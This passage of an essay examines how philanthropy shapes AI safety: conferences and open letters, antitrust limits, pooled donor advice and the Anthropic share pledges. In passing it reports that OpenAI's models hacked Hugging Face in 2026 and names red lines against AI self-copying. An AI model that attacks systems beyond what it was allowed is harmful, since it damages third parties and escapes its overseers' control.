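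In practice, parties rarely know which game they are in. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, describe a "regulation dilemma" between countries that is arguably harder to escape than a prisoner's dilemma. But they also say that most countries don't want to be the first to restrain themselves without knowing that others will follow, which sounds more like an assurance game.

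Convenings often end in a public statement, which can create common knowledge in a way that private conversations can't. If every company's chief scientist privately fears a race, each may still think the others are unconcerned. Once they all sign the same text, each knows that all of them are worried and that the others know this too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, said it wanted to create common knowledge with its one-sentence statement of 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it.

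### Puerto Rico, 2015

An organiser has to choose a host and guests, set confidentiality rules, get somebody to draft a text, publish it, and find a body or fund to continue the work. The Future of Life Institute took all of these steps twice.

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and held its first big meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, the institute and a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks supported the meeting. Some leaders of the field helped to organise it, which may have made it easier for a new nonprofit to attract others. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a committee of eleven, including all three founders of DeepMind, Google's Peter Norvig and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz.

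The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anybody's remarks without permission. On both full days they left more than two hours free for small groups on the beach. They put off the most divisive questions, such as whether machines would have goals of their own, until late on the second day, after the guests had discussed law, economics and how soon human-level AI might arrive.

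Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worked with the physicist Max Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey to draft an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey worked, more than 5,000 people signed, including researchers at DeepMind and Facebook. The main risk to signatories was to their reputations, since an AI researcher who worried publicly about superintelligence could look like a crank. They did not have to give up any business. Thousands were willing to speak up together, so a meeting and a letter can probably solve this kind of assurance game, in which people will act if they expect others to.

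Within ten days of the meeting, Elon Musk, who had spoken at it, gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, so he might have given the money without the meeting, though perhaps later or to somebody else.

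By August the Future of Life Institute (2015) had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this, about a sixth. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its money. Six of those eight had gone fairly well. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the whole programme, but Open Philanthropy thought its own effect on the field's growth was probably small because the programme would have gone ahead without it.

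Open Philanthropy may have had more influence through its advisers than through its money. Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thinks those four would probably have failed without him. Its main contact for the programme believed the benefits justified the money but was less sure they justified the substantial time he spent on it.

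The review also says that Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers relabelling work they were going to do anyway as safety research, which is a reason to distrust the count of papers. Researchers have a reason to do this when a letter makes a subject respectable and a grant programme follows.

### Asilomar, 2017

The second meeting took place at Asilomar in California in January 2017, and Open Philanthropy, Musk and Tallinn were among its sponsors. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Google's co-founder Larry Page among the guests. The list was also broader than the one for Puerto Rico, with speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union.

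This time the organisers wanted the guests to agree on principles, and Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they did it. Staff collected ideas from published reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed the guests before they arrived and revised the list. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the principles and sometimes produced competing versions. Everybody then voted on every version, and each of the 23 principles in the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

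With a bar that high, slightly more than a tenth of the guests could block anything they disliked, which favours vague wording. Under the fifth principle of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The principle doesn't specify the standards or who would check them. A company could endorse it and rush out a model the next day without clearly breaking it. In the assurance game, A learned that B approved of cooperation in general, but learned very little about whether B would wait a month.

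People could also support a principle while disagreeing about what it meant. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from problems such as job losses.

The principles had some influence. California's legislature endorsed them in a resolution in 2018, which created no legal duties. The eighteenth principle, against an arms race in autonomous weapons, continued a campaign that the institute had begun with an open letter in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review* counts over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories, including Hassabis and Norvig. In September 2026 the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments and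 several international bodies. Ministers there called on states to begin negotiating a treaty that November.

Cooperation between developers went worse. Musk and Sutskever, who were both in Puerto Rico, started OpenAI with Altman and others in December 2015. Amodei and Jack Clark, who were both at Asilomar, left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder may have believed that his company would be more careful than its rivals, but with each new company, every developer needed more confidence that the others would wait before it made sense to wait itself.

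Nobody can say how much the two meetings contributed to this. Some of these people would have met anyway, and Musk already distrusted Google's control of DeepMind. Although a host can choose the guests and the agenda, it cannot control what the guests do with their new contacts.

### Biologists, rival countries and a joint fund

Other convenings have asked different people for different things. The table shows who would have to act for each one to succeed.

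| Convening | Who took part | What it produced | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria group | Biologists and security researchers | A paper in *Science*, December 2024 | The biologists and their funders |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Chinese and Western scientists, from October 2023 | Joint statements on red lines | Governments and developers |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies, two foundations and two donors, from October 2023 | Just over $10 million for research | The researchers it pays |
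| Interim International AI Institution | Nobody yet | A proposal, September 2024 | A donor first, then governments |

The mirror bacteria group has the clearest result. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, but natural life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, as might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody can build such a cell yet. Open Philanthropy staff helped gather scientists to study the danger, including some who had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The resulting paper, which has 38 authors, recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for attempts. A new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, then supported further meetings, including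 in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

The group succeeded under conditions that do not hold for AI. The scientists who could have built the cells took part in the meetings, no large company depended on the work, and the technology was probably at least a decade away. Once a biologist believed that mirror bacteria could escape and kill people everywhere, she had little to gain from building them, even if a rival went ahead. The meetings therefore worked mainly by giving scientists evidence of the danger, and much less by reassuring them that their rivals would also hold back. An AI developer that accepts its technology is dangerous still has billions of dollars to gain from it, and has rivals that may build it first.

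The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They first met near Oxford and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to help people build weapons of mass destruction, or to copy or improve itself without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that countries could verify.

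None of these scientists can make commitments for a government or a company. Defenders of such meetings usually cite Pugwash, a series of conferences between scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one in 1957, and historians often give the series some credit for the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Pugwash scientists could work out privately how each side might detect the other's tests, and diplomats could use that work once their leaders wanted a treaty. The Dialogues could be useful in the same way, but so far participants have agreed much more about which AI systems are unacceptable than about how China or the United States would detect the other building one.

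Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with the Patrick J. McGovern and Packard foundations, Eric Schmidt and Tallinn. It pays independent researchers to study and test frontier models. Coefficient alone gave about 15 times as much to technical safety research in 2025 as the fund had at its launch, so a foundation that only wanted to pay for research hardly needed the companies. But the companies can add access to their models, which a foundation cannot buy elsewhere. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund until it closed in 2025 and the Frontier Model Forum, an association the companies control, took over. Researchers who want the fund's money to test these companies' models must now apply to the forum.

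Harris and Deb (himself a managing director at Omidyar Network) want philanthropy to go further and create an institution before governments agree to one. One or more donors would give tens of millions of dollars to employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years. The experts would help any legislature writing AI rules, try to make different countries' rules compatible, and work on shared standards, such as watermarks for AI-generated content. The United Nations could then take over the institution. The price looks about right, since $30 million over three years would cover 55 experts at around $180,000 each per year, including travel and meetings.

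Their main precedent is the $1 billion that the media owner Ted Turner promised to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding its dues. But Turner gave to an organisation that already had nearly every country as a member, whereas the new institution would have no members, and a government that disliked its advice could ignore it. Harris and Deb call the institution "interim" because they accept that it would eventually need a democratic mandate. As another model of what philanthropy can do, they cite the Gates Foundation's $531 million for the World Health Organization in 2018–2019, which made the foundation the second-largest donor. That example also shows how much an international body can come to depend on one donor.

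No donor appears to have taken up the proposal. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. That weakens the case for a stopgap, although neither body has the staff to help a small country draft a law at short notice.

### Statements that nobody has to obey

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures. No leading developer announced a pause. Musk signed the letter, although he had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks earlier.

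The letter did little to help a company that wanted to pause. It included no way to check whether rivals had stopped and no penalty if they hadn't. It also treated the companies unequally. OpenAI already had GPT-4, so a rival that agreed to train nothing more powerful would have had to stay behind or, at best, catch up. If everyone waited, that rival would have gained less than the 10 points in the table, so it would have needed more confidence that the others would wait before it agreed to do the same. A pause that began when each company reached a given level of capability would have been fairer, but harder to define.

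The letter's defenders can say that it was never likely to stop anybody and that it got politicians to take the subject seriously. That may be true. The extinction statement came out two months later, and the heads of the leading companies signed it, but it contained no specific requests.

### Who gets invited

Agreement among the people at a meeting is less useful if those who could undermine it are absent. The programme at the Asilomar conference had only one speaker from a Chinese company, Andrew Ng of Baidu, so an American developer could not have learned much there about whether its Chinese competitors would slow down.

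Campos and Schiff call the movement against extreme AI risk an elite-led project and cite critics who describe AI safety as a "near-monoculture". If everyone at a meeting reads the same blogs and depends on the same donors, 90% support for a principle is weak evidence of what anybody else thinks. Harris and Deb want funders to include labour, civil rights and privacy groups early, because new technologies often harm people whom nobody had thought to consult. But inviting a wider range of people makes agreement harder, and will usually lead to a vaguer text or none. A funder that needs two companies to settle a technical standard should probably invite engineers from those companies, while one that wants a law needs support from many more people.

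### Competition law

Rival AI companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. A company risks a fine of up to $100 million, its managers risk up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

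Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable. No court has ruled on a joint pause in AI training. A judge might treat a short delay for testing more leniently than price-fixing, but few company lawyers will want to risk a test case.

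A philanthropic host could be liable too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict sales to its discount competitors. Each agreed on condition that the others did the same. A go-between would solve an assurance game in much the same way, so a host should take legal advice before it passes one developer's release plans to another.

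Companies can usually share safety research and testing methods without this danger, as long as each decides for itself when to release its models. American law also protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. European law allows some agreements between competitors if the companies can prove that consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

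### Lightcone's offices

Shared offices can also bring people together on an ongoing basis. From 2021, Lightcone Infrastructure ran offices in Berkeley where people working on AI risk could work, eat together and run into one another. It closed them in March 2023, though people were still using them. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had come to doubt that the community they served was making AI safer, since its members had helped to start and staff the leading AI companies.

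Habryka objected that full desks and new collaborations, which most hosts would count as success, measure how much an office helps its users, and that if some of those users speed up AI, a better office makes things worse. The office's closure was a rare case of an organiser acting on such a doubt. But Habryka had no good way to measure the harm either, and a funder that closed every project with an uncertain effect would have very few left in this field.

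### The calls of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It has over 106,000 signatures. The institute also makes grants, as it did after Puerto Rico, so this is a case of a philanthropy organising a joint call to hold back AI.

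The call with the most support inside the companies came in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The petition soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic publicly supported it.

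No philanthropy is known to have organised it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped. Guidelight develops standards and assessments for safe frontier AI development, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a profile of one of its researchers. In 2023, Encode, then called Encode Justice, and the Future of Life Institute wrote a joint letter on AI licensing. Nonprofits like these usually depend on donations, so philanthropy may well have paid for some of the work. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the signatories, works for the OpenAI Foundation, but his signature is not evidence that the foundation had a role.

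The organisers seem to have learned from the pause letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi points out that their letter asks only for preparation and avoids words such as "pause", so people can sign it even if they think slowing down now would be a mistake. The letter also carries less risk under competition law because it addresses its request to a government.

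More people will sign a small request, but each signature then provides less information. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Rivals can infer from his signature that he wants the option to slow down, but they learn almost nothing about whether Google would use it.

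At least four of the signatories, Amodei, Clark, Anca Dragan and Jan Leike, had been at Asilomar in 2017. One principle from that meeting calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve themselves. Nine years later, the statement they signed warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that the world still lacks the tools to slow it down together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that such tools may be necessary. He also wants the companies to start designing them without waiting for the government.

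## Advising other donors and pooling their money

Donors, like AI companies, can get stuck waiting for each other. A funder that knows a field well can help other donors coordinate and so influence how they spend their money. It can publish its research for them, recommend grants to them privately, run a fund that several of them pay into, match their gifts, or announce a joint commitment with them.

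### Two donors who like the same project

Suppose Ann and Ben each have $1 million to give away. They both like a project that needs $1 million and would do 10 units of good. A second million would add only 2 units. Each also has a second choice, which they think would do 6 units of good but the other thinks would do only 2. The table shows how much good Ann expects from their two gifts together.

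| | Ben funds the project | Ben funds his second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann funds the project | 12 | 12 |
| Ann funds her second choice | 16 | 8 |

Ann does better by leaving the project to Ben if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to pay for it, and the same is true for Ben. If each thinks the other is 60% likely to pay, they both fund their second choices and the project gets nothing. Each of them values that outcome at only 8.

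The opposite mistake is displacement. Suppose Ben was going to fund the project, but Ann funds it first, so Ben gives to his second choice instead. Ann believes she paid for the project, but it would have gone ahead without her. Her million in effect went to Ben's second choice, and by her own estimate the result is 4 units worse than if she had asked him first.

If Ann and Ben share their plans, they can each give $500,000 to the project and $500,000 to their second choice. Each then expects 14 units (10 + 3 + 1). But talking also gives them a reason to bluff. If Ann convinces Ben that she will never fund the project, he pays for all of it and she gets 16 units. Donors who expect to like many of the same projects should therefore agree on how to split the cost before they discuss a particular project.

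### From one couple's adviser to a shared one

Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that when she and Moskovitz started giving, they found no organisation set up to help donors like them. Good Ventures never hired its own staff and relied on the team that became Coefficient Giving. Tuna says they always intended other donors to use the team's research, but in the early years the team concentrated on the couple's own money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors.

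The team changed its name that November partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. It also reorganised its work into funds for causes such as global health, AI safety and animal welfare, which outside donors can join, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Donors who give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety can also get quarterly or annual recommendations that fit their interests. A month before it changed its name, Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety. It usually preferred advising donors separately to pooling their money in a central fund, because in policy work it matters whose money a group takes. A conservative think tank benefits from having recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones. The groups would lose that benefit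 if those donors all paid into one American fund.

The philosopher Rob Reich questions the power of foundations, but he thinks many donors should use such advisers. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with Alexander Berger, he says that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their fortunes in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff. He thinks they can usually manage only two of the three. Donors who give through Coefficient can use its staff of about 180.

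### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives, asks several recommenders to judge the same applications and uses software to combine their views. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do as the applicant's total rises. After the recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves, the software simulates them taking turns giving away their shares of the budget in small amounts. Each amount goes to the applicant that the recommender rates highest at that point, taking into account what the others have already given. The funders decide how much to rely on each recommender and can adjust the final grants.

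In this simplified example, two recommenders rate three projects and give $1 million per turn.

| Project | Recommender 1: first million, second million | Recommender 2: first million, second million |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Y | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Z | 1, 0 | 10, 3 |

If each recommender has $1 million, X and Z get the money and Y gets nothing. A committee that averaged the scores would have ranked Y first, with 6 against 5.5 for both X and Z. The fund designed its procedure to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everybody mildly likes.

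The procedure also reduces displacement, because nobody pays for something that another recommender has already covered. But a recommender can gain by misstating her scores. Suppose each recommender has $2 million. The first gives her second million to Y, and the other then gives his second million to Z. If she had pretended that Y was worth only 2, she would have given her second million to X and he would have paid for Y. By her true scores, the result would have been worth 20 instead of 17. The discussions between recommenders should make this kind of bluffing easier to spot.

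### Humanity AI

Some foundations coordinate much more loosely. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network lead it, and the other members include the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations. The group's priorities are democracy, education, work, culture and security, and its members are mostly concerned with who controls AI and who benefits from it.

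Part of the money goes into a common fund. Each foundation also makes its own grants in line with the shared aims, so the ten do not have to agree on every project. A member can count grants it would have made anyway, so it is unclear how much of the $500 million is new money. A public commitment may still help, since a foundation's board will find it harder to cut an AI budget it has announced jointly with nine other foundations. The commitment averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

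### Are outside donors' gifts worth more?

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically direct outside donors to AI safety grants that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending. Marginal spending here means the least valuable grants that Good Ventures still makes, not its average grant.

It gave four reasons. Good Ventures turns down some excellent projects, including some conservative groups that work on AI policy. Many organisations want several donors, so that no single one supplies most of their budget. Other funders may notice things that Coefficient has missed. Finally, the field is short of money. Philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

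The second reason could account for a large part of the claimed advantage. Suppose a group will take only half its money from Good Ventures, so each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to give another. The group does 10 units of good per million dollars, and Good Ventures' marginal grants do 6. If Ann gives the group $500,000, her money does 5 units of good. Good Ventures' matching $500,000 also does 5, instead of the 3 it would have done elsewhere. Ann's gift therefore adds 7 units, or 2.3 times what $500,000 achieves at Good Ventures' margin. To reach 5 times, the group would have to do 18 units per million, three times as much as a marginal grant. A good project that Good Ventures won't fund could also have a high multiple, because it may get nothing unless an outside donor pays.

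The other two reasons support the range less well. A general shortage of money makes Good Ventures' dollars more valuable too, so it doesn't explain why other donors' dollars should be worth more. And a donor who only follows Coefficient's recommendations is unlikely to correct Coefficient's blind spots.

Coefficient also benefits from the claim, because it attracts donors and each new donor gives Coefficient more influence. Coefficient chose the grants, judged their quality and set the standard for comparison, and it published the range without a calculation. But the same article recommends Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise donors independently. The claim is probably right for the first few donors to a conservative think tank, but each new donor leaves fewer such gaps for the next to fill.

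### How much new money is coming

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, published a widely read essay about a "third wave" of American philanthropy. According to Smith, Ransohoff estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. She assumed that the owners would spend 10% of that, or $37 billion, each year.

Berger told Asterisk's audience that these numbers were reasonable rough estimates but highly uncertain. He pointed out that $40 billion a year would be about five times what the Gates Foundation gives, but would add less than 10% to total American giving. About half of the assets belong to the OpenAI Foundation, and much of the rest will probably go to causes other than AI.

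Reich doubts the 10% figure. He says rich people have tended to give 1% to 1.5% a year, and at 1.5% the same $370 billion would yield only $5.6 billion. At the 5% that private foundations must pay out, it would yield $18.5 billion. He particularly dislikes donor-advised funds, where money can sit indefinitely. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich noted that some accounts could still pay out nothing. Reich also thinks the estimate could be too low, because donors who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years have good reason to spend their money before then.

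### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the share price fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. Over those eight days, the value of the pledge rose from about $100 billion to $165 billion.

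*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes two other pools of Anthropic shares meant for public purposes. One is a Public Benefit Fund that holds 5% of the company. The other comes from a programme that adds one or three shares for each share an employee pledges. About half the staff take part in the programme.

| Pool | Value at $83 a share | Value at $122.18 a share | When the money can move |
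|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $165 billion | Mostly from late 2027 |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match (estimate) | $66 billion | $98 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $103 billion | No timetable yet |

The founders' pledges have no legal force, so no charity can sue if a founder changes their mind. Anthropic's listing documents call the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. Employees who have put shares into a donor-advised fund, by contrast, cannot take them back. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that the fund therefore has no minimum payout and need not file public tax returns.

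Most of the shares cannot be sold yet. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, many employees must schedule each sale 60 days ahead. The next release is on 15 December, when smaller shareholders may sell up to 303 million shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. OpenAI has not yet gone public but may do so in 2027.

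A charity that hires staff now because of these pledges takes a serious risk. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities that had relied on its founder's Future Fund lost grants it had promised them, and some had to return money. Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody should be able to reclaim their past donations, but a fall in the share price could destroy much of the value of what they have pledged but not yet given. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He expects the founders to keep their promises eventually.

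### When donors own shares in the company their grantees judge

Suppose an auditor that reviews Anthropic's safety claims gets half of its $20 million budget from Anthropic's employees. It reports a serious flaw, and the share price falls by 5%. The auditor loses $500,000 if the employees' gifts fall in proportion, but $10 million if the employees take offence and stop giving. Offending donors is therefore probably a greater risk to the auditor than lowering the share price, and it may soften its report even if no one has threatened it. Donors also influence the field by choosing whom to fund, because they will tend to choose groups that think about AI as they do.

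Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends reviews by outside bodies that have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the drafting of that policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to such reviewers. It is unclear whether a reviewer would still count as independent if half its donors held Anthropic shares.

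Transformer compared how three organisations handle such gifts. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. This rule would allow a gift from an ordinary engineer, though METR says it has been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations. METR still depends on the companies for access to their models.

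Tarbell, the journalism group that publishes Transformer, has a stricter written rule. It refuses money from companies that build or deploy the most advanced AI, and currently from their employees too.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies, and this has already caused it trouble. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a strong result on the test, because its contract with OpenAI had kept it from doing so earlier. Outsiders had good reason to wonder whether OpenAI had cheated, though nobody has shown that it did.

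None of the three policies, as Transformer describes them, deals with money that passes through a fund. An Anthropic engineer whose gift Tarbell would refuse could instead give to an adviser that supports Tarbell. If the adviser alone chose the grants, the engineer could not punish Tarbell for a hostile article, so the fund would offer some protection. But the adviser would still want to keep Anthropic's employees happy so that they would give again.

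### Groups that want a pause

Campaigners who want to halt AI development expect to get little of this money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's employees are also the kind of donors Coefficient wants to advise.

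The critics' concern applies even to donors who act in good faith. An employee whose savings are in Anthropic shares may sincerely prefer research that makes models safer while the company keeps growing. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. If most of the field's money came from people with this view, few organisations would study or promote a pause, even if no donor had refused to consider one.

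Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz no longer owns his Anthropic shares personally. Coefficient may have turned PauseAI down because it thinks pause campaigns do not work. Either bias or honest disagreement could explain the refusal, so Elmore's case would be stronger if she showed that Coefficient also avoids other work that would cost Anthropic money, such as lobbying for rules the company opposes.

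Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, would like Anthropic's employees to spend their money to improve their own industry, because they know it best. But he doubts they can resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held to account. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. These safeguards could restrict Anthropic, though they might restrict less careful rivals more.

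Pause campaigners can also look for donors whose wealth doesn't come from AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. His gift helps explain how the institute can campaign against superintelligence without the support of people who own AI shares.

### Many donors with one adviser

Even if no donor owned AI shares, having most of them follow the same adviser would be risky. Suppose a competent adviser rejects 30% of good projects and approves 30% of harmful ones. If every donor follows that adviser, a good project has a 30% chance of getting nothing. With three equally competent advisers who judge independently and can each fund a project alone, that chance falls to about 3% (0.3³). But a harmful project's chance of getting money rises from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³), because it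 gets funded if any of the three approves it.

Independent advisers are most useful for projects that can do little damage, such as a training course. For a project that might speed up AI development or spread dangerous biological knowledge, a donor should find out who has already refused it and why.

Other funders could correct some of Coefficient's mistakes. Coefficient admits it was slow to see how much more useful technical safety research was becoming, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. A whole field can also suffer when one funder changes its mind. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and the people working in those areas had to find other donors.

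Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise donors on AI. But advisers who read the same research and hire from the same community will often make the same mistakes, so having three advisers may provide much less protection than in the example. Transformer and Asterisk, which have published frank discussions of these problems, also receive money from Coefficient. Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like his on well under half of the new money. The share could be higher in AI safety, where Coefficient already dominates.

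## Investments, purchase promises and prizes

Most AI safety funders give to charities, which need new funding every year or so. A company can instead support itself through sales. A funder can help such a company by buying shares, lending it money, promising to pay for a product that does not exist yet, or offering a prize.

### Why a funder might want a company

Carol N and Austin (2026) make the case for companies in *Don't default to nonprofit*, written on behalf of the funding platform Manifund. A company can sell shares to pay for its growth, which a nonprofit cannot legally do, and it can reinvest what it earns. It can also pay staff partly in shares, which helps it compete with AI companies for engineers. It gets feedback from customers within days, while a nonprofit may wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds. Companies also depend less on grantmakers, whose numbers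 are unlikely to grow as fast as the money available.

A donor who puts money into a company gets no charitable deduction. The deduction lets someone who pays tax at 37% give 59% more (1 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.59). Carol N and Austin think an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth far more than that. Such a chance makes an organisation 1.9 times as big on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), so the company comes out ahead, but not by a wide margin. The comparison assumes that a company ten times the size does ten times as much good.

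Ben Stewart, who works at Longview but was speaking for himself, questioned that assumption in a reply. He expects the few companies that earn enormous profits and the few projects that do enormous good to be mostly different organisations. He argued that reaching either extreme usually takes an obsessive founder, and that nobody can be obsessed with two goals at once. He added that if a lot of charitable money is about to arrive, nonprofits will find it easier to grow than they used to.

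Customers pay only for benefits they receive themselves. Suppose a monitoring tool would save an AI company $1 million a year in damage to its own systems and save outsiders another $9 million. If the tool costs $2 million a year, the company will not buy it, although its total benefit would be five times its cost. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was this kind of harm, because OpenAI chose the safeguards and Hugging Face suffered the attack.

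Some work has no paying customer, such as research for publication, public advocacy and help for those who cannot pay, including animals. Carol N and Austin would mostly leave this work to nonprofits. They also think a watchdog for AI companies probably should not take money from those companies.

### What American tax law allows

A private foundation in the US can buy shares in a company as a programme-related investment, which works like a grant that may come back. The IRS, the federal tax agency, applies three tests:

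1. The main purpose must be one of the foundation's charitable purposes.
2. Earning income or owning something that rises in value must not be a significant purpose.
3. Influencing legislation or elections must not be a purpose at all.

The investment counts towards the foundation's required yearly payout. If the company later returns the money, the foundation has to pay out that much more.

For the second test, the tax agency considers whether somebody who cared only about profit would probably have invested on the same terms. A chance of high returns does not rule an investment out. The Federal Register (2016) gives the example of a drug company that could develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people, but expects too little profit to do so alone. A foundation buys shares in a subsidiary set up to develop the vaccine. In exchange, the subsidiary must publish its research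 and sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford.

In another example, a foundation buys shares in a recycling company on the same terms as earlier investors. The purchase qualifies because the company had tried and failed to find enough other investors on those terms. A foundation could probably defend buying shares in an AI testing company that investors had turned down, but it would have a much weaker case if other investors were eager to buy. Whether the company is registered as a public benefit corporation makes no difference. It helps the foundation's case to decide at the start when it will sell, and to tie that decision to its charitable purpose.

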